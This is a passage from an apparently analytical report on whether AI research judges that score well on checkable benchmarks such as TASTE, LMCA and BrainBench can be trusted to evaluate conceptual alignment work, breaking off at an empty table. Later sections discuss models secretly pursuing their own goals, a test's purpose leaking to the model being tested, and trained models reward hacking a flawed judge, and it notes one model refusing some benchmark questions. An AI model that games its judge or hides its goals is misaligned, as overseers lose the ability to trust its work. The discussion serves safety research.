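The near-perfect results on DTBench make the remaining gap look smaller than it is on the other two tests. If Opus 5 also got 98% of the DTBench questions right, it would have 58 of the 60 percentage points above the 40% expected from guessing. That is 97 on the index's scale and contributes about 19 points. The other 54 points would have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD, which are together worth 80. Opus 5's weighted average on those two would then be about 68, compared with a ceiling of about 89.

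The best models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. The August scores don't cover the leading models of late 2026, and neither does TASTE, whose newest model dates from July.

Different models also do best on the index and on TASTE. Opus 5 leads the index but scored 51% on the main version of TASTE. Judging arguments may take different skills from judging proposals, but the TASTE score is too noisy to show this, especially since Opus 5 scored 62% when asked for its own opinion.

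### What agreement with a few raters can show

A high score on either test means that a judge can predict what certain experts think. The judge could do this in at least three ways, which are not equally valuable: it may recognize the same merits and faults as the experts, it may have learned their personal tastes, or it may be using a shortcut.

Shortcuts are a particular concern in LMCA. The researchers warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that their own long critiques are almost always strong. The index score compares critiques across the whole dataset, so a judge could earn a lot of credit by recognizing the type of author. Suppose that half the critiques are model-written with an average rating of 0.15, that the rest average 0.45, and that the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge that correctly identified the type of author every time, and used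 no other information, would have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels, for an LMCA score of 50.

Those numbers are invented, and the real advantage may be smaller. The researchers deliberately added model-written critiques that their best AI judges disagreed about or had wrongly rated highly, which makes crude rules less reliable. A tester could measure the remaining problem by scoring model-written and human-written critiques separately. A similar bias in the labels would still be hard to rule out, because the raters could often tell when a model had written a critique even though the source was hidden.

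Personal taste is harder to separate from quality because one person supplied most of the ratings in LMCA and two supplied most of the labels in TASTE. Models in TASTE that were given examples of the researchers' past judgments often searched them for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. One model wrote in its explanation that the researcher tended to mark down proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data. That pattern may accurately predict the researcher's judgments, but it is weak evidence of whether a proposal is good.

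Expert opinion is still better evidence than a popularity count, because the raters read the work and had to think about its content. The Aunt Dahlia example shows that a fault in an argument can be demonstrated without an experiment. The first critique plainly fails once someone points out that a report of a moral belief is not a moral claim. A label based on that kind of fault is nearly as secure as a label on a proof. The rating of the critique about freedom is much less secure, because it depends on an intuition that other competent people don't share.

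The most encouraging result in LMCA is that raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion could still largely agree on its strength, which suggests they were judging the argument and not just rewarding their own side. But most of the evidence comes from a small group of colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results. Baig and colleagues likewise say their ten researchers may not represent the field, and they recommend that future projects assign raters to narrower areas of expertise. That should reduce disagreements caused by ignorance, but it could also leave each proposal to people from one school of thought. A tester could guard against this by recruiting raters from rival schools and reporting agreement within and between schools separately.

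Even with better raters, these tests can't reliably identify a judge that is better than the people who supplied the labels. A judge that copies the raters' habits, including their mistakes, could outscore a perfect one. The tests can show that a judge is much worse than the experts, which is useful while most models are still near chance on TASTE. As models improve, disagreements with the labels will more often be due to rater mistakes, and someone will have to re-examine the argument to tell whether the rater or the judge was wrong.

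## Whether judging skill carries over between fields

A high score in one field is a reason to trust a judge in another only if judging in both fields draws on the same ability. The table compares seven of the main tests. Scores are percentages of correct verdicts unless the table lists another measure.

| Test | What the judge assesses | What the label certifies | Items | Best human score | Best AI score | Main shortcut |
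|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Competition proofs | An expert found the proof correct or incorrect | 292 proofs | 90.4% agreement between two graders | 90.8% | Rejecting every proof (64%) |
| Wen and colleagues | Pairs of machine-learning ideas | Which idea had the higher reported benchmark score | 1,585 pairs | 48.9% on NLP pairs | 77% overall, 64.4% on NLP pairs | Preferring complex or specialized methods |
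| Gordon and colleagues | Social science findings | Whether a new study found the same effect | 103 findings | 73% | None on these findings | Trusting low p-values (73%) |
| BrainBench | Pairs of neuroscience abstracts | Which result the study reported | 200 pairs | 66.2% | 81.4%, average of 15 models | Picking the usual result |
| SciJudgeBench | Pairs of titles and abstracts | Which paper had more citations | 1,000 pairs | None | 82.7%, right in both orders | Preferring fashionable topics |
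| TASTE | Pairs of AI safety proposals | Which proposal one researcher preferred | 92 pairs | 77% | 60% | Learning one researcher's tastes |
| LMCA | Critiques of conceptual positions | How experts rated the critique | 1,461 critiques | 0.139 away from another expert (0 is identical) | 0.208 away | Recognizing model-written critiques |

AI judges beat people at comparing machine-learning ideas and recognizing neuroscience results, but trail them on alignment proposals and conceptual arguments. These results don't establish that the AI judges' skill fails to carry over between fields. People have an advantage on TASTE and LMCA that they lack on most of the other tests, because the labels are their colleagues' opinions and a researcher who shares a colleague's mistakes gets credit for them. The AI scores also come from different models, some from 2023 and some from 2026, so the table can't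 show how any one judge does across fields.

### Correlations between benchmarks

If judging skill were general, the models that did best on one test would tend to do best on the others. The closest large body of evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, where the model answers questions and does not judge research. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give these last two figures the wrong way round, which contradicts its main result.)

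If scores roughly follow bell curves, the model that does better than another on one benchmark also does better on a second about 80% of the time when the benchmarks are in the same category, and about 75% of the time when they are in different categories. Changing the subject therefore seems to make very little difference.

But correlations like these can arise without any shared skill. Suppose a tester gives a proof-grading test and an idea-comparison test to ten models from 2023 and ten from 2026. The older models average 40 on both tests and the newer ones average 70. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 5, and a model's score on one test reveals nothing about its score on the other. The correlation across all 20 models is then

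15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9

because each generation's average is 15 points from the overall average. Someone choosing among the 2026 models would still learn nothing about their skill with ideas from their scores on proofs.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost anything. According to Epoch AI, this wide range of models helps explain high correlations even on some benchmarks where current models do differ.

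In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by release date and calculated the average correlation among four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It was 0.90 for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven from the following six months, and 0.43 for four later ones. Krakauer sees signs of growing specialization in this drop. Four models are too few to confirm that, and by then the best models scored close to full marks on some benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, one would expect this drop if much of the usual correlation came from comparing old models with new ones.

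General capability alone could also explain the size of Epoch AI's correlations. Epoch AI combines its benchmarks into a single capability index, and the median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90. Two benchmarks that share only general capability would correlate at about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is more than the 0.73 observed. The 0.90 is somewhat too high because the index includes the benchmarks themselves, but even 0.85 would give 0.72.

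### One ability or many

General capability could be what makes a good judge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why models improve at many tasks together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all the tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on all of them.

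Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. In Epoch AI's analysis, a single component accounts for about half the variance in scores. A second, weaker component distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The number of components depends on which models and tests researchers choose, and the *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three.

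In the deep world, a judge that became better at checking proofs would also become better at judging conceptual arguments. In the contingent world, it would become better at judging those arguments only if someone trained it to, which is hard because labels are scarce. Correlations between benchmarks would then reflect which tasks developers had chosen to work on, and these may not include conceptual alignment research.

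### How much noise could explain

Opus 5's judging skill does not seem to carry over between fields. It led the Conceptual Reasoning Index of Cooper and colleagues but scored near chance on TASTE. Baig and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading model on general tests of AI agents, also scored near chance.

However, Opus 5's TASTE score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the score rose to 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, also scored 62% on that version, but its score dropped noticeably without a few proposals that appear in many pairs.

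The 19 models' scores on TASTE have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 expected if each model had guessed on its own set of 92 pairs. That comparison slightly overstates the noise, because the models all saw the same pairs, so chance tends to affect them alike. Scores are also somewhat consistent between the two versions of the instructions, with a correlation of about 0.59 between scores for predicting a researcher's choice and scores for the model's own judgment. But both versions use the same pairs, so a model that was lucky in one was probably lucky in the other.

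A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between judges. For TASTE, 0.4 seems a reasonable guess, and perhaps a generous one. Low reliability makes two tests look less related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose that skill at judging proposals and skill at judging arguments have a true correlation of 0.8, and that the index has a reliability of 0.9. The expected correlation between scores is then

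0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48

If 20 models gave this result, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.76. Dividing both ends by 0.6 to correct for noise puts the true correlation between 0.08 and the maximum of 1, so the two skills could be anything from almost unrelated to identical. Telling a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4 would take about 100 models, far more than there are leading models at any one time.

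A longer test would help more. With 1,000 pairs of the same kind, TASTE's reliability would rise from 0.4 to about 0.88. The expected correlation would then be 0.71, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.88 for 20 models.

Even a precisely measured correlation between judging proofs and judging arguments wouldn't show whether judging skill carries over, because general capability could explain it. If scores on each test correlate at 0.7 with general capability, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other even if the tests share no other ability. A tester would have to check whether the models that judge proofs better than their general capability predicts also judge arguments better than it predicts.

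Two other details complicate comparisons between the tests. Fable 5 refused some questions on both, and the researchers filled the gaps partly with answers from other Anthropic models. A reader of the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and had no web search. With more time, a different model might have come first.

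### Training on mathematics, testing on other tasks

Training experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare the same model before and after training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 models with strong results in mathematics and found that most of the models' gains had not carried over to other kinds of task.

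They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone, using two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct ones.

| Score (%) | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
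| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model's results in every row of the table. Imitation improved its mathematics nearly as much, but made it worse at programming, medical questions and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

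The rise in planning scores from 10.7% to over 65% probably overstates the transfer from mathematics problems. The starting model had not gone through the usual training to answer users' questions, so it may have failed many planning questions by not giving an answer in the expected form. Excluding the planning test, the average of the other three reasoning tests rises from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, and only to 37.5% with imitation.

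Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model's choice of words. Reinforcement learning changed it less, and mostly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so". Imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning the model can already do, while imitation makes it write more like another model.

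Some results for research judges fit this pattern. In Mule and colleagues' study, the judge that did best outside its own leaderboards was trained with reinforcement learning. So were the SciJudgeBench judges whose gains carried over from computer science to other fields. But these fields all have labels, and Huan and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, by contrast, models gained little from added reasoning, a skill developers train largely on mathematics and code.

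### Training judges

A judge's training can fail to carry over even within one field. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each judge saw a problem with two solutions by the same AI model and had to pick the one that reached the right answer. Some solutions came from weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and some from stronger models, which solved about 45%. Singh and colleagues used all nine combinations of three starting models and three training methods.

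All nine judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. Part of this drop may occur because a strong model's mistakes are harder for anyone to spot. A better measure of the effect of training is how much judges improve on the stronger models' solutions after training on such solutions. They improved in every case, though only slightly if they learned by imitation. They also did fairly well on the weaker models' solutions.

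The judges also did somewhat worse on problems they had not seen in training, even when the same models wrote the solutions. Both findings matter for alignment research because a judge there would face new questions and work by newer models than the ones it had trained on.

Training on more kinds of material might produce a more general judge. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained judges of two sizes on 2.5 million examples from mathematics, programming, tool use and other reasoning. The larger judge, FARE-20B, started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and outperformed it by 0.6 to 15.3 points on all five tests that involved comparing pairs of answers. The largest gain was on a test of whether a model uses tools properly, a skill for which they had made training examples by inserting errors into correct tool calls.

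These results are only weak evidence of transfer, because the tests cover much the same fields as the training data. They also show how much general capability matters. GPT-5, without this training, beat FARE-20B on four of the five tests, by more than 20 points on two. FARE-20B came much closer to GPT-5 at finding errors in the steps of mathematical solutions, a task for which all its training examples came from mathematics. Training that closely matches the test can evidently make up for a large difference in general capability.

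The most relevant experiment would test a judge on conceptual arguments before and after training it on proofs, machine-learning ideas or citations. LMCA would be a better test than TASTE, because TASTE has only 92 pairs. Assuming that the judge's hits and misses before and after training correlate at 0.5, TASTE could reliably detect a gain of about 14 points, but a smaller gain could easily go undetected.

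### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Another approach is to predict a model's performance on a new task from the abilities the task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They argue that an average score is a poor guide to performance on any particular question, since a model that scores 79.8% on a mathematics competition may fail an easy problem and solve a hard one.

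ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven describe abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five describe areas of knowledge, and two describe other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. Each question gets a level on every scale, where 0 means it does not require the ability. For example, one question asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

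The method works in three steps:

1. An AI model rates the demands of each question in a large collection.
2. The model under test answers the questions, and its successes and failures at each level show how much of each ability it has.
3. A statistical model learns to predict success from the demands, and then makes predictions for new questions.

Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it is too weak in the second ability, although it has more than enough of the others.

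In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The method predicted success on new questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Models trained for long reasoning did better at logic and quantitative problems and also at understanding other minds, which suggests that some benefits of such training extend beyond mathematics and code. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study also found that current benchmarks often test abilities they were not designed to test.

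A tester could use the same scales to compare what grading a proof requires with what judging a conceptual argument requires. If judging the argument required little beyond what the judge had already handled elsewhere, the judge's score on proofs would be better evidence of how well it judges such arguments. If it required much more knowledge or understanding of other minds, the tester would know which other tests to add.

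But the predictions come from questions with known answers. Conceptual work may also require an ability that none of the 18 scales measures, such as noticing that a definition of honesty doesn't cover misleading selections of true statements. In that case, the ADeLe ratings would suggest that a judge was ready when it wasn't. Researchers could check for this by testing whether ADeLe predicts which LMCA critiques a model misjudges, using the expert ratings as labels.

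### How far human expertise carries over

People have both general ability and specific skills. Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. According to Krakauer, a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores on a set of such tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether this reflects one underlying ability or many overlapping ones. Epoch AI is similarly unsure whether AI models are in a deep or a contingent world.

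Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had taken opposite views of expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust under two conditions. The field must have regular patterns that connect what the expert sees with what happens later, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced firefighters often meet both, while stock pickers generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a professional may have good intuitions about one part of a job and bad ones about another.

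Chess shows how specific learned patterns can be. In experiments that Chase and Simon published in 1973, a master who looked at a board for five seconds could reconstruct far more of a real game position than a beginner. When the pieces were placed at random, most of that advantage disappeared. Specialization may add little where feedback is poor. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, published in 2005, found that experts were hardly more accurate in their own specialty than outside it.

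These conditions help explain why NLP researchers did no better than chance at comparing ideas from their own field. The field probably has patterns that help predict which ideas work, since a trained model found some, but researchers get little practice. Carrying out one idea took about 100 hours in the study by Si and colleagues. Someone who finishes three projects a year sees about 30 outcomes in a decade, whereas Wen and colleagues trained their model on 6,000 pairs of ideas.

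Conceptual alignment researchers get even less feedback on whether their conclusions are true. They mostly learn how colleagues react, which may teach them to predict colleagues' opinions. They get better feedback on their arguments, because colleagues can point out a false step. We should therefore expect experts to be better at finding faults in an argument than at predicting which line of research will matter. The high agreement among LMCA raters and the low agreement among TASTE researchers before discussion fit this expectation, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

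By the same reasoning, a mathematician who is good at finding gaps in proofs might also be good at finding gaps in conceptual arguments, but not necessarily at choosing research projects. None of the seven tests in the table can confirm this, because none compares the same people's judgments in two distant fields. Such a study would be fairly simple. Alignment researchers could grade proofs, compare machine-learning ideas and forecast replications, and the organizers could check whether those who did well also agreed more with independent raters on LMCA.

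### Many items but few fields

Proxy domains provide thousands of items, but only a few fields. Suppose a judge averages 75% across five fields, and its accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best forecast for a sixth field is also 75%, but the 95% range around that forecast is wide:

2.78 × 10 × √(1 + 1/5) = 30 points

The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five fields give only a rough estimate of how much accuracy varies between fields. The judge could score anywhere from 45% to 100% in the sixth field. Adding more pairs in each of the five fields would barely narrow this range, since almost all the uncertainty comes from differences between fields.

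Adding fields narrows the range, but with 20 fields it would still be about 21 points in each direction. To forecast better, testers would need to learn why a judge does well in some fields and badly in others, which is the kind of question ADeLe tries to answer. The calculation also assumes that the sixth field is chosen at random, but conceptual alignment research was chosen because it has few labels, and judges may have had little chance to learn in such a field.

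TASTE also has fewer independent judges than models. Nine of its 19 models come from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and two from Google. If the scores of models from the same company correlated at 0.5, the 19 would provide roughly as much information as six unrelated models. With six models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.48 would run from about −0.5 to 0.9.

Models from different companies have much in common too. Krakauer notes that they are trained on overlapping internet text and that developers try to improve scores on the same benchmarks. On BrainBench, the same pairs tended to be difficult for different language models, while people mostly had difficulty with other pairs. Giving all seven tests to ten people with different training would therefore probably reveal more about transfer than giving them to ten more models from the same few companies.

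## Whether success in checkable fields justifies trust in a judge of conceptual alignment work

Suppose a judge has done well at grading proofs, comparing machine-learning ideas and forecasting experiments, and a funder wants to use it to choose among conceptual alignment papers. The case for trusting the judge has three premises:

1. The judge is accurate in the tested fields.
2. Judging conceptual alignment work takes the same skill.
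3. Nothing about alignment research keeps that skill from working there.

Carlsmith describes two ways of evaluating something. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow its claims, or look into the authors' reputations and the publisher's review process. A judge's scores in other fields are like an author's reputation. People need those scores most when they can't assess the judge's verdicts themselves, which is also when they are least likely to notice that the judge doesn't deserve their trust.

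### Accuracy in the tested fields

In at least one field, leading models already match experts. In the experimental design test described earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 used computing time 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% confidence interval), at about a thirtieth of their cost. But the test supplies the research problem, whereas much conceptual work consists of deciding what the problem is.

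An average score can also hide the failures that matter most. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. One version predicts ordinary driving slightly better, while another handles rare hazards better. The first may have the better average score even though it is far more dangerous. A research judge could likewise be right about most routine papers and wrong about the few that would change what an AI company does.

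Their remedy is to split the goal into many requirements, each with its own examples and pass mark, so that a high score on one can't make up for failing another. They also prove that if a tester draws 60 requirements at random, uses 35 examples of each, and passes the system only if it meets the pass mark on all 60, there is at most a 5% chance of passing a system that misses more than a tenth of all requirements by more than 10 percentage points.

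Seven fields are far fewer than 60. Even if the tester measured accuracy perfectly in each field, a judge that fails in a third of all fields would pass seven randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the population from which the tester drew the requirements. Conceptual alignment research is outside the population of fields with outcome labels, so passing more of those fields would not extend the guarantee to it.

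### How far alignment research resembles other sciences

Whether conceptual alignment work takes the same skill depends on how it differs from the tested fields. Carlsmith sorts research into three groups by how people evaluate it.

In "number go up" research, success means improving a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text. Some alignment work has this form, for example reducing how often a model cheats on tests or flatters users.

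In "normal science", people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and how to interpret its result. Experiments and formal methods such as mathematics constrain the answers. Carlsmith thinks fields progress more slowly where these constraints are weak, as in economics, where controlled experiments are often impossible. By this standard, empirical alignment research is well placed, because researchers can look inside a neural network and repeat an experiment at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a brain.

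Conceptual research has no such checks when people need to evaluate it. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include early proposals to supervise AI through debate, attempts to define agency, and the overall argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. People have made some progress in philosophy and politics without such checks, but their disagreements are widespread and long-lasting.

Proofs, benchmark scores, replications and experimental results come from the first two groups. The second premise therefore amounts to the claim that judgment developed with regular checks also works without them. The correlations and training experiments in the previous section are consistent with this claim but do not establish it.

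Success in checkable fields more plausibly justifies trust in some parts of a judge's alignment work than in others. A judge that can find a false step in a proof may well find one in an argument about deceptive models. But a judge that relies on knowing which machine-learning methods usually win has no comparable record of past alignment arguments to draw on. No labeled test measures whether a judge notices that a definition fails to capture the intended concept. A funder who trusts a judge because of its proof-grading scores should therefore give more weight to its objections to specific steps in an argument than to its ranking of research directions.

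Carlsmith offers some grounds for optimism. In April 2025, Carlsmith considered leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. AI companies also have commercial reasons to improve judgment on fuzzy questions, since customers want good product designs and business strategies. However, they may focus first on automating AI development, where success is easier to measure, and improve judgment in fuzzier fields too late to help with alignment.

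### Why nobody can measure the transfer directly

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* if human judgment of it is systematically flawed. They are most concerned about the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

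One hard-to-supervise task in such an assessment is deciding how much a substitute measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about a more powerful system. Another is combining evidence. If ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if every paper is correct given that theory. A third hard-to-supervise task is deciding which research directions to fund, and funders would want a research judge to help with this.

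People can't train an AI model well on such tasks by rewarding the answers they approve of, because their approval is unreliable. The alternative is to train it on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. In one of the paper's examples, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that gets good at the easier task may have learned what drives honest behavior. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may only have learned to predict their results.

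To find out which of these happened, researchers would have to evaluate the model's work on the real task. They turned to the easier task because they could not do that. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways out of the circle:

- **Predicting the transfer.** Researchers could learn enough about how AI models generalize to say in advance when a skill will carry over. They would then not need to evaluate the real task.
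- **Improving evaluation of the real task.** Researchers could find better ways to check the work itself, for instance by splitting a large question into smaller ones or by having two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. This is called *scalable oversight*.

Splitting up a safety assessment leaves two unsolved problems. Some of the small questions still need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a weak model is to a strong one. The answers also share assumptions, and existing methods for recombining them have no good way to account for this. Splitting still helps if each small question is easier to judge than the original.

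### What could go wrong in alignment itself

Even a judge with the right skill could do worse on alignment research than in other fields, partly because the usual way of discovering mistakes is missing. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to argue that science can progress despite poor judgment, because later work exposes the errors. In alignment, an error may come to light only when someone deploys a dangerous system.

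*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company that wants an AI model to make money can train it on a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole business. Each stage is riskier than the last but more informative, and the company can survive some mistakes. The note argues that alignment may have no such sequence of survivable tests.

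A judge will also have to assess more and more work by AI models. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in such work to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI models also make mistakes that no person would make, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, a model might name the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some future arguments may be too complex for any person to follow.

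There is some evidence that AI judges have trouble with AI writing on conceptual subjects. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques from LMCA, the collection of expert-rated arguments. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the model gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 written by AI models and to 10% of the 42 written by people. Part of this gap may arise because LMCA's makers selected AI-written critiques that other AI judges were likely to overrate. But a funder would face a similar selection if applicants used AI judges to polish their proposals.

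### Leike and Pfau on training with researchers' own judgments

Another option is to train the judge on alignment research itself, which avoids relying on transfer from distant fields. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only need an AI that is about as good at research as they are, and whose work they can still understand, because it can do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence. Leike suggests collecting training data for research taste if that is what the models lack.

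Jacob Pfau, who wrote the paper with Bowkis and two others, raised three objections in a comment on the post. The first is that human science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and correct each other, whereas one model doing most of the research would make the same mistakes everywhere. The second is that research involves fuzzy judgments throughout, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check them all. The third is that Pfau expects human examples to become a weaker guide for models. People have written many plain explanations of proofs, for instance, and models can learn from them what makes an explanation good. When models work beyond what people can do, they will have no such examples and will depend more on people's preferences between outputs.

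Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expects that for a period people will still review the important results and be able to correct for these errors. Leike also thinks most of the small fuzzy judgments don't matter much. Leike replied to the concern that human examples weaken by saying that a human-level researcher doesn't need to generalize far beyond human ability, because developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same work.

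The training experiment on LMCA supports this last point, as it suggests that a small amount of data from the target itself can improve a judge a lot. Fine-tuning Qwen on a few hundred expert ratings closed about half the gap between it and the much stronger Opus 4.8 on critiques held out from training. The fine-tuned model gave none of the very weak critiques a rating of 0.9 or more, and the improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded. On one of the five data splits, training for longer cut the ranking error by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053.

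However, these ratings come mostly from one person, so the experiment mainly measures agreement with that person. It shows that developers can bring a judge closer to an expert's opinion, which is what Leike's plan requires at human level. It doesn't address Pfau's concern about shared errors, which remains even if each verdict is as good as an expert's. If five researchers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A single model that is right 90% of the time is better than any one of them, but replacing all five with it raises the error rate from 6% to 10%. Real researchers share many assumptions, so the loss would be smaller in practice, but asking the same model five times would also help less than taking five independent votes.

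Pfau added that the models might become too good in ways people can't understand. A new doctoral student relies on explicit reasoning, while an experienced researcher has instincts that are hard to put into words. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop such instincts quickly. People would then have to follow the model's taste without being able to check it, or give up much of the benefit of automation. At that point, data from human researchers would no longer cover what the judge is doing.

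### How much one test result should change one's mind

Since nobody can observe whether a judge is good at conceptual work, a test in another field can only make it more or less likely. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a judge is good at conceptual work. The funder also estimates that 90% of judges who are good at conceptual work would pass a certain test in a checkable field, and that 60% of the others would pass too. If the judge passes, the probability that it is good becomes

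(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39%

and if it fails, the probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.03 / 0.31 = 10%.

A pass therefore raises the funder's estimate by 9 points, and a failure lowers it by 20. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current 30%, so the less likely result has to move the estimate further. The judge has a 69% chance of passing, and 0.69 × 9 is about equal to 0.31 × 20.

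When most judges fail a test, a pass is more informative than a failure, the reverse of what happens with an easy test. If 40% of good judges pass and only 10% of the others do, a pass raises the probability that a judge is good from 30% to 63%, while a failure lowers it only to 22%.

The funder also learns little from a failure if good judges often fail for reasons unrelated to conceptual work. Someone excellent at philosophical argument who knows no neuroscience might do badly on BrainBench. If 65% of good judges and 60% of the others pass, a failure lowers the estimated probability that a judge is good only from 30% to 27%. Failures caused by refusals, formatting problems or a test with too few questions are similarly uninformative.

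Passing several tests is weaker evidence if general capability alone lets some judges pass them. If the results were independent given whether the judge is good at conceptual work, five passes at the original rates would raise the estimate to 76%. But suppose the judges that are bad at conceptual work fall into two equal groups. One is highly capable in general and passes each test 90% of the time, as good judges do, while the other passes 30% of the time. Bad judges still pass 60% of the time overall, but five passes now raise the estimate only to 46%. Further tests barely raise it, because they can't separate good judges from bad ones that are generally capable. Treating the passes as independent would be the same mistake as counting ten papers that share an assumption as ten pieces of evidence.

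All these pass rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without labels for conceptual alignment research. The calculation is useful because it makes people state how often they think a bad judge would pass. Their estimate would be low if they think judging skill is general, and high if they think models mostly learn each field's patterns.

### Using a judge to train other models

Developers may also want to use the judge's verdicts as rewards when they train AI models to do research. A good test score is then much weaker evidence that the judge can be trusted. A test uses ordinary submissions, whereas training pushes a model toward whatever the judge rates highly, including by mistake. If a judge approves one in 1,000 bad papers, a test with a few hundred papers would probably not reveal the flaw. But if a model produces 5,000 different bad papers during training, there is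 a 99% chance that the judge will approve at least one, and the model will then be trained to write more like it. Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is called *reward hacking*.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's score predicts what happens in training. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its ratings of answers to general requests. They then used each small judge to train other models and had gpt-oss-120b rate the results. Agreement in the table runs from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

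| Small judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Outcome when used for training |
|---|---|---|
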